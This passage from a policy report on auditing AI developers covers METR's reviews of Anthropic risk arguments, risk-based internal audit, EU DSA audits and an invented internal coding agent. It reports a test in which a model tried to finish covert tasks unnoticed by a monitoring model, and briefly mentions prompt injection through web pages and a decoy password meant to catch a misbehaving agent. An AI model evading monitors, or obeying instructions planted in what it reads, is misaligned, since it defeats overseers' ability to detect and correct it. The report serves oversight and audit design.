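An auditor can also audit a single argument. The developer argues that a particular risk is acceptably low, and the auditor checks whether the evidence supports that claim. For example, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, covers the February edition of the report.

Anthropic claimed there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. It reasoned that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and that AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields. Since the model had reached the ceiling of most automated tests, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

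METR saw the survey questions, an internal review of the risk report, and some results from the company's monitoring for faster AI progress. From an earlier review, it also had five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. It found several weaknesses in the argument:

- The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even a unanimous result would have left room for a substantial risk.
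- The survey's title and wording may have nudged staff towards ruling the danger out. Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose first answers implied more risk.
- One of those five never directly gave the answer that Anthropic attributed to everyone.
- Anthropic gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.
- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example if people still chose the direction and AI did the rest.

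METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR relied substantially on outside evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had substantially automated any risky field. An auditor working at release wouldn't have had those months of experience. METR published two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to correct some of its wording, including the miscounted survey answer. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but didn't, and it redacted nothing.

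The choice of unit affected what METR could find. A test of Opus 4.6 might have shown that the model was too weak to automate research, but nobody would have learned that the company had reached the same conclusion on poor evidence. That matters because the company may use the same kind of survey for a stronger model. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a different argument about Opus 4.6, in which METR thought Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly. A single verdict on the model would have hidden this difference in how Anthropic handled evidence in the two arguments.

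A safety argument can also cover more than one release. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. The case covered use inside and outside the company, as well as future models within a stated scope. But the developer decides what to argue, and the auditor may have no reason to look beyond the argument's premises. If the developer argues that a model lacks some ability, the auditor may never examine the permissions of an agent its engineers use. The auditor would have to check whether the company monitors that agent if the argument were that it monitors all its internal agents.

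Reviews of arguments go out of date too. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March and published it on 8 May. Between those dates, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model that the review doesn't apply to.

### Same weights, different behaviour

Some findings about a model apply to more of its deployments than others. If skilled testers try hard to get a model to do something dangerous and it can't, that is good evidence about every deployment with similar tools and computing power. But if the model can do it and a filter stops it, the finding covers only deployments with that filter.

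In some areas, developers are losing the reassurance that their models aren't capable enough to help cause serious harm. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. It judges the remaining risk low because of classifiers, access controls and protection against theft of the weights, among other measures. That judgement doesn't apply to employees who use the same weights without the classifiers.

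The September system card also contains direct evidence that settings change behaviour. In Anthropic's tests, the safety instructions on claude.ai, its consumer site, improved how the model handled harmful requests. In another test, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete covert tasks without a monitoring model noticing. It succeeded in 22% of attempts without extended reasoning and 13.9% with it. An auditor who tested only one of those settings would have misjudged how well the monitor worked in the other.

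The Code of Practice partly addresses this problem by requiring evaluators to match the expected context of use, including equivalent tools and supporting software, and to take account of integrations the company is planning or considering. This brings the main deployments into a model audit, but it helps less with a tool that one team builds after the audit.

### Checking that production matches the test

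Defenders of model audits can answer that auditors should test a complete configuration and then confirm that the company uses the same one. The first step is to document every part of the configuration, including easily overlooked settings such as how long the model reasons and which requests go to another model. For the weights, the auditor can record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file that will almost certainly change if the file does.

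Model reports could supply some of this record. Signatories to the Code must describe the versions on the market or in use and provide the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends including the prompts for all the company's systems that use the model, such as its website, mobile apps and programming interface.

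The auditor then compares the record with what is running. Engineers can recompute the hash on the production servers and export the current settings, preferably with the auditor choosing the servers and watching. A dishonest company could still report the hash of the tested file while running a different one. Some hardware can produce a signed statement of the software it has loaded, which makes this substitution harder. The Code mentions such hardware as a way to protect weights from theft, and an auditor could use it here too.

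Auditors can also compare the tested copy with the public product from outside, by sending both the same prompts and using ordinary accounts to reach the public one. Models often answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor compares the pattern over many answers instead of looking for exact matches. The prompts should include some that trigger the filters. With Fable 5.1, for example, an auditor could send prohibited hacking requests through each interface and see whether Opus 4.8 takes over. If a company diverts a random 5% of requests to another configuration, and the auditor can tell when that happens, 60 requests give about a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

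To guard against configuration drift, the company would also have to log every change to the recorded settings and report it to the auditor. The auditor could agree with the company in advance which changes are trivial and which require a new test.

This largely answers the objection for a public product with a few stable configurations. It is harder to apply inside the company, where the auditor needs to know that a tool exists before comparing it with anything. An agent used by engineers might have the tested weights and instructions but also be able to write to code repositories the test didn't cover. To find out whether that is safe, the auditor has to examine the agent's permissions and the team that approved them.

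## The case for auditing controls chosen by risk

An internal auditor would treat the agent's permissions, and the approval behind them, as controls to examine in their own right. Internal auditors usually ask what could go badly wrong at a company, find the measures meant to prevent it, and audit the most important ones. At an AI developer, these might include a classifier, a monitoring team, an incident plan and a release committee.

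Auditors who plan this way concentrate on residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for how well existing controls work. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with cyclical auditing, which covers every area in rotation, and with audits that follow regulators' requirements. Under rotation, a company with twelve business units and time for four audits a year would need three years to audit them all, and the payroll office would receive as much attention as the team that protects the model weights.

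### From a list of risks to an audit plan

In an appendix, Gomez and colleagues describe risk-based planning in five stages:

1. **Understand the company.** Auditors read strategic plans, board papers, safety frameworks and regulatory filings to learn what the company wants to achieve and how much risk it accepts.
2. **Rate the risks.** They enter each risk in a register and usually rank it by likelihood and impact, drawing on incidents, near misses, test results and earlier audits.
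3. **Build the audit universe.** They trace how each risk could lead to harm and look for the points where a control could interrupt it. Each point is a candidate for an auditable unit, a discrete area that one audit could cover.
4. **Write the plan.** The head of internal audit proposes which units to examine, when, and with what staff and skills. The board or one of its committees approves the plan.
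5. **Carry out the audits and report.** Auditors test the design and operation of the key controls in each unit. They then report any weaknesses and follow them up.

The profession's binding rules are less specific. Standard 9.4 in the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) requires the head of internal audit to base the plan on a documented risk assessment, repeated at least once a year. The plan must be updated as the company changes, and the board must approve the plan and any significant revision. An audit universe is optional, and the accompanying guidance describes it as "one approach" to preparing the plan.

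Standard 9.4 also requires the head of internal audit to explain to the board and senior management why any high-risk area has no assurance audit in the plan. The guidance adds that the plan should list the audits that would come next if more resources were available. The board can then see some of the gaps in its assurance before it reads any findings, whereas readers of a system card get no such list.

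Standard 13.3 requires auditors to specify the activities, locations, processes, systems and period that each audit will cover. They must be free to change the scope as they learn more. If management restricts their access and the two sides can't resolve the matter, the head of internal audit must take it to the board. To audit monitoring under this standard, auditors must identify the systems and people whose monitoring they will examine.

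### The risk of cyber misuse

Gomez and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented risk register for an AI developer. Three risks score 15: outsiders using a model for a catastrophic cyberattack, a state stealing model weights, and a model helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The risk that tests miss a dangerous capability scores 10, and the risk that employees misuse an unreleased model scores 8. The register includes no explanation of the scale, but the scores fit the common practice of multiplying a likelihood out of five by an impact out of five.

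They then work through the cyberattack risk. Auditors map the ways in which an attack could happen, break one of them into a chain of steps, and mark the controls along it. The result is five auditable units:

| Auditable unit | Level | What it should do | What the auditors check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluation | Model | Identify hacking ability | Whether tests find it before deployment |
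| Safety classifiers | Model | Block dangerous outputs | Whether they still work when attackers try to get past them |
| Post-deployment monitoring | System | Detect misuse | Whether it recognises patterns of misuse in production |
| Incident response | System | Contain the damage | Whether the company can stop confirmed misuse and repair the harm |
| Deployment decisions | Governance | Decide whether and how to deploy | Whether those deciding give enough weight to hacking ability |

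Suppose a criminal group wants to use a public model to break into a hospital's network. Capability tests should have shown that the model could help, so the release committee should have required safeguards. A classifier should block the group's requests. If it doesn't, monitoring staff should notice the pattern, and the incident team should close the accounts and warn the hospital. If any of these controls fails, the developer depends more on the rest.

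Some units protect against several risks. The incident team would also respond if someone stole the weights, so an audit of that team gives the board information about more than cyber misuse. This is an advantage over arranging audits by product, where auditors might examine the same incident team repeatedly, or each assume that another auditor had examined it.

The sample plan allots 100 days to capability evaluation in the first quarter, 100 days to classifiers in the second and 80 days to incident response in the third. Capability evaluation comes first because its residual risk is the highest and is rising, and because other assurance depends on it. Incident response is included partly because nobody has tested it. For that audit, the auditors would ask for the team's procedures, its incident logs, the results of rehearsals and details of how the company can withdraw a faulty version.

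The sample omits post-deployment monitoring and deployment decisions. It is an illustration and may show only part of a year's work, so the omission doesn't mean that Gomez and colleagues consider them unimportant. Still, after 280 days of auditing, the board would have no findings on whether the company notices misuse.

This approach depends heavily on the risk ratings. The engineers' agent from the opening case fits best under misuse by employees, which has the lowest score in the register and no date for its last assessment. If that score were too low, the auditors might never collect the evidence that would correct it. The IIA recommends that internal auditors validate the company's key risks themselves, and rely on management's information only after concluding that its risk processes work.

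Ratings can also go out of date between annual assessments. Gomez and colleagues cite two disclosures by Anthropic about cyberattacks that used its models. In August 2025, the company reported that humans were still closely directing operations. By November, it had found a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work. The risk rating in a plan written that summer would have been too low by the end of the year.

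### Systems and governance

System-level audits examine the technology and staff around a model. They cover weight protection, access to unreleased models, logging, detection of unusual activity and incident response. Gomez and colleagues see realism as the main advantage of these audits, because auditors can test controls in live production. They can check whether the logs record the relevant exchanges, whether anyone acts on alerts, and whether staff could contain an attack in practice.

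Much of this work resembles ordinary technology auditing, so auditors can borrow methods from the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or from COBIT, a widely used framework for governing corporate IT. They need less specialised knowledge of AI than someone testing a model for dangerous capabilities. But an audit of the systems can't establish whether the company was right to deploy the model, because that depends on what the model can do.

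Governance-level audits examine who makes the important decisions and what they know at the time. Auditors might check whether the board oversees dangerous capabilities, whether the company has kept its published safety commitments, and whether its public statements are accurate. They rely mainly on documents, interviews and walkthroughs.

The findings of a governance audit may not reflect what is happening in the company's systems. At Equifax, an auditor who examined only the governance documents could have reported favourably even though the company had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues also cite audits connected with Boeing's 737 MAX that found systematic failures to follow documented procedures.

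Auditors can reduce this problem by following one decision to the systems it was supposed to change. If a release committee approved a model on condition that staff monitored it for hacking, the auditors can check when the monitoring began, which users it covered and who received the alerts. Gomez and colleagues expect audits that combine the levels, which they call "multi-level", to cost the most overall, though auditors could save some effort by using the same evidence for more than one level.

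### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Schuett argues that frontier developers need a permanent internal audit function because their risks are unusually hard to manage. Dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, models can spread quickly, and companies struggle to prevent harm once a model is in use. Internal auditors could identify risk management practices that don't work and give the board a more accurate picture of the danger. They could also be a contact point for whistleblowers, such as an engineer who knows that nobody reads an agent's logs and needs to tell someone outside the team that built the agent.

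The evidence for these benefits comes from other kinds of companies. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention, including a 2012 study by Steinbart and colleagues that found internal IT audits can improve information security. These associations may partly reflect well-run companies investing more in auditors. Schuett found no earlier investigation of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

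He also acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its benefits depend on whether individual auditors can recognise ineffective practices. Staff who have to help the auditors would notice the friction, but capture is harder to detect. The IIA's warning signs include managers restricting access to information, pressing auditors to suppress findings, or cutting the audit budget until auditors can't do their job.

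Risk-based planning gives managers a less conspicuous way to influence an audit than refusing access. Managers supply much of the information behind the risk ratings, so they can steer an audit away from internal tools by persuading the auditors that those tools are low-risk. Having auditors report directly to the board offers limited protection if the auditors believe the rating.

An auditor who understands audit procedures but not AI agents might confirm that a monitoring team reviews its alerts on time, without realising that the agent's actions never generate alerts. Specialists can help, but the auditor first has to recognise that one is needed.

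### What Commitment 8 asks of the board

Commitment 8 of the EU's Code of Practice gives signatories a reason to organise this kind of assurance. According to Gomez and colleagues, the board is responsible for overseeing systemic risks, and the assessments it receives must cover how the company identifies, prioritises, reduces and monitors them.

Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* also requires a signatory to describe in its safety framework how it allocates responsibility. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by an invented developer, has a section on risk responsibility that covers dividing duties, allocating resources and promoting a healthy risk culture. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can take enforcement action from 2 August 2026 under the rules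 that the Code helps companies meet.

An internal audit function would be one way to meet the commitment. But a board could receive regular, well-evidenced reports about public products and still hear nothing about internal agents. Directors could guard against this by asking to see the audit universe, including the units nobody has examined.

### Signs of internal audit at OpenAI

OpenAI appears to be building an internal audit function. Its undated job advertisement, *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader*, describes the function as new and says the person hired would develop a "risk-based audit and advisory strategy". The work includes AI risks in areas such as model governance, monitoring and human oversight. The person hired would examine system logs, code repositories and access arrangements, which is where an auditor would look for problems with an AI agent used by engineers.

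A second advertisement for the same team, OpenAI's *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader*, covers subjects such as financial reporting, procurement, payroll and regulatory compliance. Neither advertisement mentions tests for dangerous capabilities or the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main policy on catastrophic risk. The advertisements are good evidence that OpenAI wants internal auditors who could examine some safety controls, but they don't show that any such audit has taken place.

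Two details are relevant to the limits that Schuett describes. First, OpenAI lists both jobs under Finance. The IIA gives an example of an arrangement that may impair independence, in which the head of internal audit reports to the chief financial officer and also audits the treasury. The Finance heading doesn't establish who the head of OpenAI's audit team reports to, and OpenAI promises independence and reporting to the board in the advertisements. Second, OpenAI wants knowledge of AI risks for the technology role but will accept a demonstrated ability to learn quickly instead.

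Evidence of safety audits elsewhere is also limited. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence of assurance about whether developers followed their own safety frameworks. METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety arguments don't provide that assurance, because each deals with a particular risk.

### One control, run in three ways

The main weakness of auditing by control is that a single entry in the audit universe can stand for several different practices. Post-deployment monitoring is one unit in the example from Gomez and colleagues. A company might have one policy for it, such as a rule that staff must watch all deployed models for signs of cyber misuse. But the people who carry out the policy could be working in quite different conditions, as in this invented company:

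| | Consumer app | Programming interface | Internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the monitoring | A central safety team | Staff who manage customer accounts | The engineers who built each agent |
| What they use | Classifiers and human review of flagged chats | Usage statistics and a short-lived record of requests | Action logs, with no automatic alerts |
| What misuse might look like | Someone asks for help breaking into a network | A customer's software sends many small tasks that look harmless separately | An agent runs commands that resemble ordinary engineering |
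| What an auditor needs to know | Whether reviewers act quickly enough | Whether staff can connect related requests | Whether anyone outside the team reads the logs |

An auditor who tested monitoring only on the consumer app would learn little about the programming interface, where staff see less of what each customer's users are doing, and almost nothing about the internal agents. METR found uneven monitoring when it assessed four developers, which gives some reason to take this concern seriously.

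Sampling alerts from the whole company might not help. Auditors often test a control by sampling cases where it operated, such as 50 alerts, and checking how staff handled each one. In this company, the internal agents generate no alerts, so none of the 50 could come from them. The auditors might find that staff handled every alert properly and miss that the control doesn't exist for the internal agents.

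The audit could also miss the internal agents because of how the risk is worded. The example concerns misuse by outsiders, and the monitoring unit covers misuse "in production", so staff might reasonably conclude that an internal tool belongs somewhere else. But an outsider could steal an employee's password and use the agent, or hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads. The agent therefore belongs under external attacks as well as under misuse by employees.

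### When to divide an auditable unit

A defender of this approach can reply that the auditors drew up the list badly. They should divide an auditable unit wherever the owner, tooling or configuration differs. Owners with different priorities may disagree about which alerts matter. Different tools can fail in different ways. Two teams with the same tool can still get different results if one has raised the alert threshold or switched off part of the logging.

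Under this rule, post-deployment monitoring at the invented company becomes three units. Its iPhone and Android apps could share one entry if the same team monitored them with the same software and settings.

The rule fits the profession's guidance. The IIA's *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan* accepts business units, processes, projects and individual systems as auditable units, and even important suppliers if the company has the right to audit them. It recommends clearly defining each unit's objectives and initial scope, but doesn't require a separate entry for every difference in ownership, tools or settings.

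Auditors can divide every unit and list and rate the entries separately without giving each one a full audit. For monitoring, three full audits would take 240 days, assuming 80 days each, the sample plan's figure for incident response. Gomez and colleagues note that revising a plan generally costs much less than carrying out more audits.

Separate ratings are useful in themselves. If monitoring is a single entry, it might receive a moderate rating because it works well on the consumer app, which has the most users. If the auditors rate monitoring of the internal agents separately, the lack of alerts and the agents' wide permissions could move it to the top of the plan. If there isn't time to audit it, Standard 9.4 requires the head of internal audit to explain the omission to the board.

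Auditors also need to know when to stop splitting controls into separate entries for each deployment. Five controls across the eight kinds of deployment described earlier would make 40 entries, and a real developer might have dozens of agents. A reasonable test is whether the control could plausibly fail in one deployment while working in another. If two agents send the same records to the same reviewers, with the same rules for raising an alert, a separate entry for each adds little.

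### Units missing from the list

Dividing units more carefully doesn't help with a tool the auditors have never heard of. A team could build an agent in an afternoon and start using it without telling anyone. The agent wouldn't be in the audit universe, so nobody could rate it or choose it for an audit. The head of internal audit wouldn't have to explain why the plan left it out, because neither the auditors nor the board would know it existed.

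The IIA recommends updating the audit universe frequently, and notes that some organisations compare it with the organisation chart and a list of roles from the human resources system. This comparison can reveal a team the auditors have overlooked, but it is less likely to reveal an agent, because an agent has no job title and its builders may be listed as infrastructure engineers.

An AI developer could search its technical records as well. Auditors could list the accounts that send requests to the company's models, find the automated accounts that can change code, and ask who is responsible for each. This would catch many undeclared agents, although the activity of an agent running under an employee's account might look like that employee's normal work.

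Conversation may fill some of the remaining gaps. The IIA observes that employees sometimes tell auditors informally about concerns they wouldn't raise in a formal meeting, especially when the auditors regularly work with one part of the business. An auditor who spent time with the infrastructure engineers might hear about the agent, because the engineers use it every day. Auditors who wait for a high risk rating before visiting that team may not hear about it.

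## The case for auditing each team, product or deployment, and how it is done

Auditors who work by team or deployment would first ask the infrastructure engineers which of the company's safety practices are in place on their team. They examine one deployment at a time and draw conclusions only about that deployment.

The main argument for this approach is that harm happens where people use a system. The damage an agent can do depends on which servers its account can reach, and a company-wide policy on permissions has no effect unless someone applies it to that account. If engineers gave the agent access to the payment system and forgot about it, auditors have to check that agent's permissions to find out.

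Specific people on the team are also responsible for how the agent is controlled. Somebody chose its permissions, and somebody decides each week whether to read its logs. Auditors who examine the unit can ask those people what they did and why, and can report their findings to someone able to act on them. A team lead who learns that the agent's actions never generate alerts can have the alerts set up, whereas telling a board that monitoring varies in quality across the company gives no engineer a specific task. The auditors can come back later to check that the team's alerts work.

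The case for auditing each deployment is stronger for internal deployments because few outsiders examine them. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that external assurance still largely left out the risks of using frontier models internally before release, which they list as misuse by insiders, theft, and harmful actions by autonomous systems. They drew partly on *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 paper by Stix and colleagues. The case for auditing teams separately assumes that practice differs enough between them to justify the extra visits.

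### Service-by-service audits in the European Union

The European Union already requires audits of this kind for large online services. Under its Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Commission can designate any platform or search engine with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company must then pay an independent auditor to examine that service at least once a year. Nineteen companies published the first round of audits at the end of 2024, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

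The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to reach a separate conclusion on each legal obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Before choosing their methods, they must estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which depends partly on the kind of service. A marketplace, for example, carries different risks from a video site. The audited company must give them access to documents, databases, test environments, premises and staff, and help them obtain relevant data from its contractors. It may not influence their choice of tests. At an AI developer, access to contractors' data would matter wherever an outside firm runs a test environment.

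The accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) wrote a separate audit report on each of Google's five designated services (Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube) for the year to 31 May 2025. Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025) counts 21 negative conclusions across 352 audited obligations, or 6%. KPMG (2026), itself a DSA auditor, calculated the same share in its analysis of that year's audits. Under the EU rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on a service negative, and all five services received a negative opinion.

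Google had fixed 11 of the 21 problems before the audit ended and doesn't describe them. The other ten negative conclusions come down to six problems:

| Obligation | Service | What EY found | What Google did or promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish terms in all 24 official EU languages | Maps | One document was in only three languages until late April 2025; another lacked two languages all year | Fixed the first; will publish missing translations "as necessary" |
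| Publish terms in all 24 official EU languages | YouTube | 24 of 33 documents lacked at least two languages | Published one in June 2025; will assess the other 23 |
| Summarise terms concisely | Shopping | One policy had no concise overview | Will add one |
| Explain how to appeal when rejecting a report of illegal content | Maps, Play and Shopping | 2 of 30 sampled cases left this out | Blamed human error; refreshed guidelines and improved quality checks |
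| Give priority to reports from trusted flaggers, organisations with a recognised role in reporting illegal content | Maps, Play and Shopping | Staff handled 1 of 4 reports late | Repaired a system that had failed to give the case priority |
| Give priority to reports from trusted flaggers | YouTube | Staff handled 3 of 10 reports late | Changed staff guidance and escalation in March 2025 |

The last two rows show that Google broke the same rule in different services for different reasons, which a single company-wide finding could have hidden. Google repaired a technical fault in Maps, Play and Shopping, while at YouTube it changed how staff notified colleagues and escalated cases. Repairing the software would not have helped YouTube's reviewers. EY didn't test YouTube's new process, so the audit provides no evidence that the change worked.

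The table also shows where Google's services aren't really separate. EY reported identical figures for Maps, Play and Shopping, and Google refers to a single late report from a trusted flagger. One mistake in a shared process seems to have led to a negative conclusion in each of the three audits. None of the ten conclusions is about Search, so its negative result must be among the 11 that Google left out.

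### How EY audited Google Play

EY's report on Google Play, published by Google (2025), shows how auditors test a single service. One obligation is to give users a quick and easy way to contact the company. EY had managers explain the process, then went through the steps itself from an internet address in the EU, trying every contact option. It read a sample of emails and support tickets to check that Google wasn't relying solely on automated replies. Finally, it asked managers whether anything significant had changed since they explained the process, and they said no. Reading Google's contact policy alone would not have shown EY what users actually experience.

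EY would find against Play on an obligation if the relevant control had failed for more than 5% of the year, or if errors exceeded 5%. The two faulty cases out of 30 were an error rate of 6.7%, which was enough for a negative conclusion.

The threshold is less helpful when it is unclear what the control is. Google inadvertently turned off the option to report illegal e-books and audiobooks in Play's Android app. Some users couldn't use it from January 2025 until at least the end of May, about 40% of the audited year. EY still concluded that Play complied, with a comment, and noted that users could report content through other apps, the web store or an online form. The control failed if it was the option in the app, but not if any way of reporting was enough.

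Auditors of AI developers shouldn't copy DSA audits in every respect. DSA auditors base their criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. Google's benchmark for letting users "communicate rapidly" is that the required steps don't hinder them from submitting a message, and it sets no time limit for a reply. Auditors can comment on a weak benchmark and still give a positive conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI to be able to set their own criteria. EY also gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of Google Play's algorithms, which an auditor of an AI deployment could hardly leave out.

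Companies have some influence over who audits them and how they present their services. The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) describes how X hired a different auditor, BDO, after FTI Consulting gave relatively critical opinions on it. In 2026, Meta combined its risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram into one document, and the page count fell by 45%. This was Meta's own assessment, not the independent audit, but it shows how easily a company can report on two services as one unit.

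Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, also found that many auditors declined to judge areas that regulators were investigating. For example, KPMG gave no conclusion on how TikTok protects minors, and Deloitte excluded seven risks at Shein. The auditors explained that regulators had information they couldn't see. As a result, readers may learn least about the parts of a service that most worry regulators.

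### Which parts of ChatGPT are the search engine?

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated OpenAI's ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, it was the first AI chatbot to receive the designation, and OpenAI had four months to meet the extra rules, which include a yearly outside audit.

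*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that these duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function. That function may be hard to separate from the rest of the product. Someone might discuss their symptoms with ChatGPT for ten minutes before it searches the web for a clinic. If a filter fails in the fifth minute, the auditor has to decide whether the failure happened inside the search function.

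The DSA selects services for audit by audience size, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT search is well above it, with about 159 million reported by OpenAI. The threshold excludes internal tools, such as an agent used by a few hundred engineers, however much damage they could do.

### Following one incident through every team

An auditor inside a developer can learn a lot by following one release or incident from start to finish. In *Auditing AI Behavior*, Diakopoulos (2026) writes that governance audits may use case studies, journalism or even ethnography to work out who knew what, where and when.

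The auditor first picks a case from records that the team doesn't control, such as the customer support queue, so that the team can't offer its best one. The auditor then builds a timeline from timestamps. For each handoff between teams, the auditor obtains the message or document involved and asks the receiving team what it understood. Finally, the auditor compares the timeline with the written procedure and looks for approvals dated after the event, missing steps, and warnings that nobody passed on.

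Suppose a customer reports at 9 a.m. on a Friday that a chatbot has explained how to disable a hospital's alarm system. A support agent replies within an hour and labels the report "answer quality". The quality team reads it on Monday and forwards it to the safety team, which confirms the problem that afternoon. On Tuesday, engineers correct the filter in the consumer app, but nobody tells the staff who run the API.

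Every team met its own deadline, yet the app took four days to correct and the programming interface still had the fault. The policies set a sensible deadline for each team, but only the timeline shows that the support team had no label for dangerous answers and that nobody was responsible for checking the other products.

### Comparing live settings with the company standard

A company standard might require certain filters, forbid certain tools, limit what an agent's account can reach, and specify what must be logged and for how long. To check one deployment, the auditor turns each requirement into a yes-or-no check on the system's settings. The auditor then exports the live settings directly from the system, because a settings document written by the team may describe what its members intended rather than what is running.

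For every difference, the auditor asks for an approved exception and checks that it hasn't expired. The auditor reviews past settings as well as current ones, because a team can correct a problem the evening before a visit. The auditor also tests that each setting has an effect. For example, a filter may be on but connected to the wrong stream of messages, which the auditor can discover by sending a harmless test request that the filter should block.

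The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, includes several of these checks in its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), which covers companies that train models. Under the guidelines, auditors should examine configuration records and access policies to confirm that deployed systems meet the company's security baseline. They should also verify that the company can detect, manually or automatically, unauthorised changes to settings, unusual access, and unexpected model behaviour.

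An automated check repeats the comparison every night, or whenever a setting changes. The company stores the approved settings in a file that the team can't edit, and a program compares them with the live ones. If they differ, the program sends an alert to someone outside the team, who approves the change or has it reversed. A check like this could have alerted Google to the missing option in Play's app within a day.

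The auditor also has to test the check, for example by changing a harmless setting and timing how long someone takes to respond. If the program sends 200 trivial alerts a week, staff will probably stop reading them. A nightly check can also miss a permission that an engineer grants at noon and removes at six. The program covers only the settings on its list, so it may miss a new tool that a team gives its agent until someone adds that tool to the list.

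### Repeating a control on one unit's records

When auditors re-perform a control, they redo the work themselves and compare the results. To audit a team that reviews flagged conversations, they might take 30 conversations, hide the team's decisions, and judge each one by the company's rules. They then ask about the cases where the two sets of decisions differ. The decisions may differ because the rules seem clear but reviewers apply them differently, or because a tired reviewer is closing cases without reading them.

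Auditors should start from a record that exists whether or not the control worked, such as a list of every command the agents ran, and check which commands should have led to an alert. If they started from a sample of alerts, they would miss agents that never generate any.

Auditors also need to know that their list is complete. Under the Cloud Security Alliance guidelines, they check this before sampling by obtaining an inventory of models developed or modified during the period and comparing it with training logs, code repositories and deployment systems. A model that appears in the logs but not in the inventory is itself a finding, and probably a good model to examine next.

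### Interviews, surveys and unannounced tests

People in different positions often describe the same control differently. An auditor might question a director, a team lead, an engineer and a contractor about who can approve a new permission for the agent. If the director names a committee and the engineer names a colleague, either people are bypassing the committee or nobody has explained the rule to the engineer. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly suggests interviewing model development leaders about security requirements and engineers about how they carry them out.

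Questions about particular events work better than questions about normal practice. "Tell me about the last permission you refused" is harder to answer from a policy document than "How do you review permissions?" Auditors should speak to junior staff without their managers present, then check important claims against records, because people misremember and sometimes hold grudges.

A survey can reach everyone on a team, including people who would never ask to speak to an auditor. It can also show that staff are afraid to use a policy, which an auditor can't learn from reading the policy. Staff might rate statements such as "I could delay a release over a safety concern without harming my career". The auditor compares the team's answers with its earlier ones and with those of other teams. A low score suggests where to hold more interviews, though it doesn't establish that managers punish people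 for raising concerns.

Surveys need a minimum group size, often between five and ten, below which the auditor doesn't report a separate result. Hiding the small group's result may not be enough. Suppose a department of 20 people has an average score of 4 out of 5. If a team of 16 within it averages 4.5, anyone can work out that the remaining four people averaged 2. The auditor has to hide a second figure or combine the small team with another.

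In an unannounced test of incident response, auditors simulate a problem and watch how staff respond. A few senior people agree to the test in advance, set limits on it, and can stop it if staff begin to shut down a system that customers need. The auditors might leave a decoy password where only a misbehaving agent would look, then use the agent's account to retrieve it. They record when an alert appears, when someone reads it, and when someone cuts off the account's access.

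A written plan might set a target of containing an incident within an hour. Testing the plan shows whether the person on duty has permission to suspend the agent, and whether the phone number in the plan still works. The result applies only to one incident on one day, so a team that responds well on a Tuesday morning could still struggle on a Sunday night.

### Auditing an internal coding agent

The engineers' agent from the opening case shows how these methods fit together. The company and all the figures are invented.

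The auditors first define the unit. It includes the agent's model version, standing instructions, tools, accounts and logs, as well as its 300 users and the six engineers who maintain it. The audit covers 1 March to 31 May. The company's login system and log storage serve many teams, so the auditors list them as dependencies and don't audit them in full.

The maintainers describe a single agent that works at an engineer's request. To check this, the auditors search the company's access records for every account that uses the agent's software. They find a second account, which runs the agent at night to repair failing tests without anyone asking it to, so they include the nightly job in the audit's boundary.

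They then take three rules from the company standard: a person must approve every change an agent makes to production code, logs must be kept for 90 days, and someone outside the maintenance team must review alerts. The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines on agents tell auditors to start with the model's documentation and its built-in safeguards, such as refusals and filtering. Those checks are useful but wouldn't show what the nightly account can do, so the auditors also export its permissions.

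The export shows that the nightly account can merge code without approval, and that the agent's logs are kept for only 14 days. The auditors therefore use the code repository, which keeps a permanent history, to check whether the agent has used this permission. The agent made 1,150 changes during the three months. The auditors draw 40 at random and look for a human approval before each merge.

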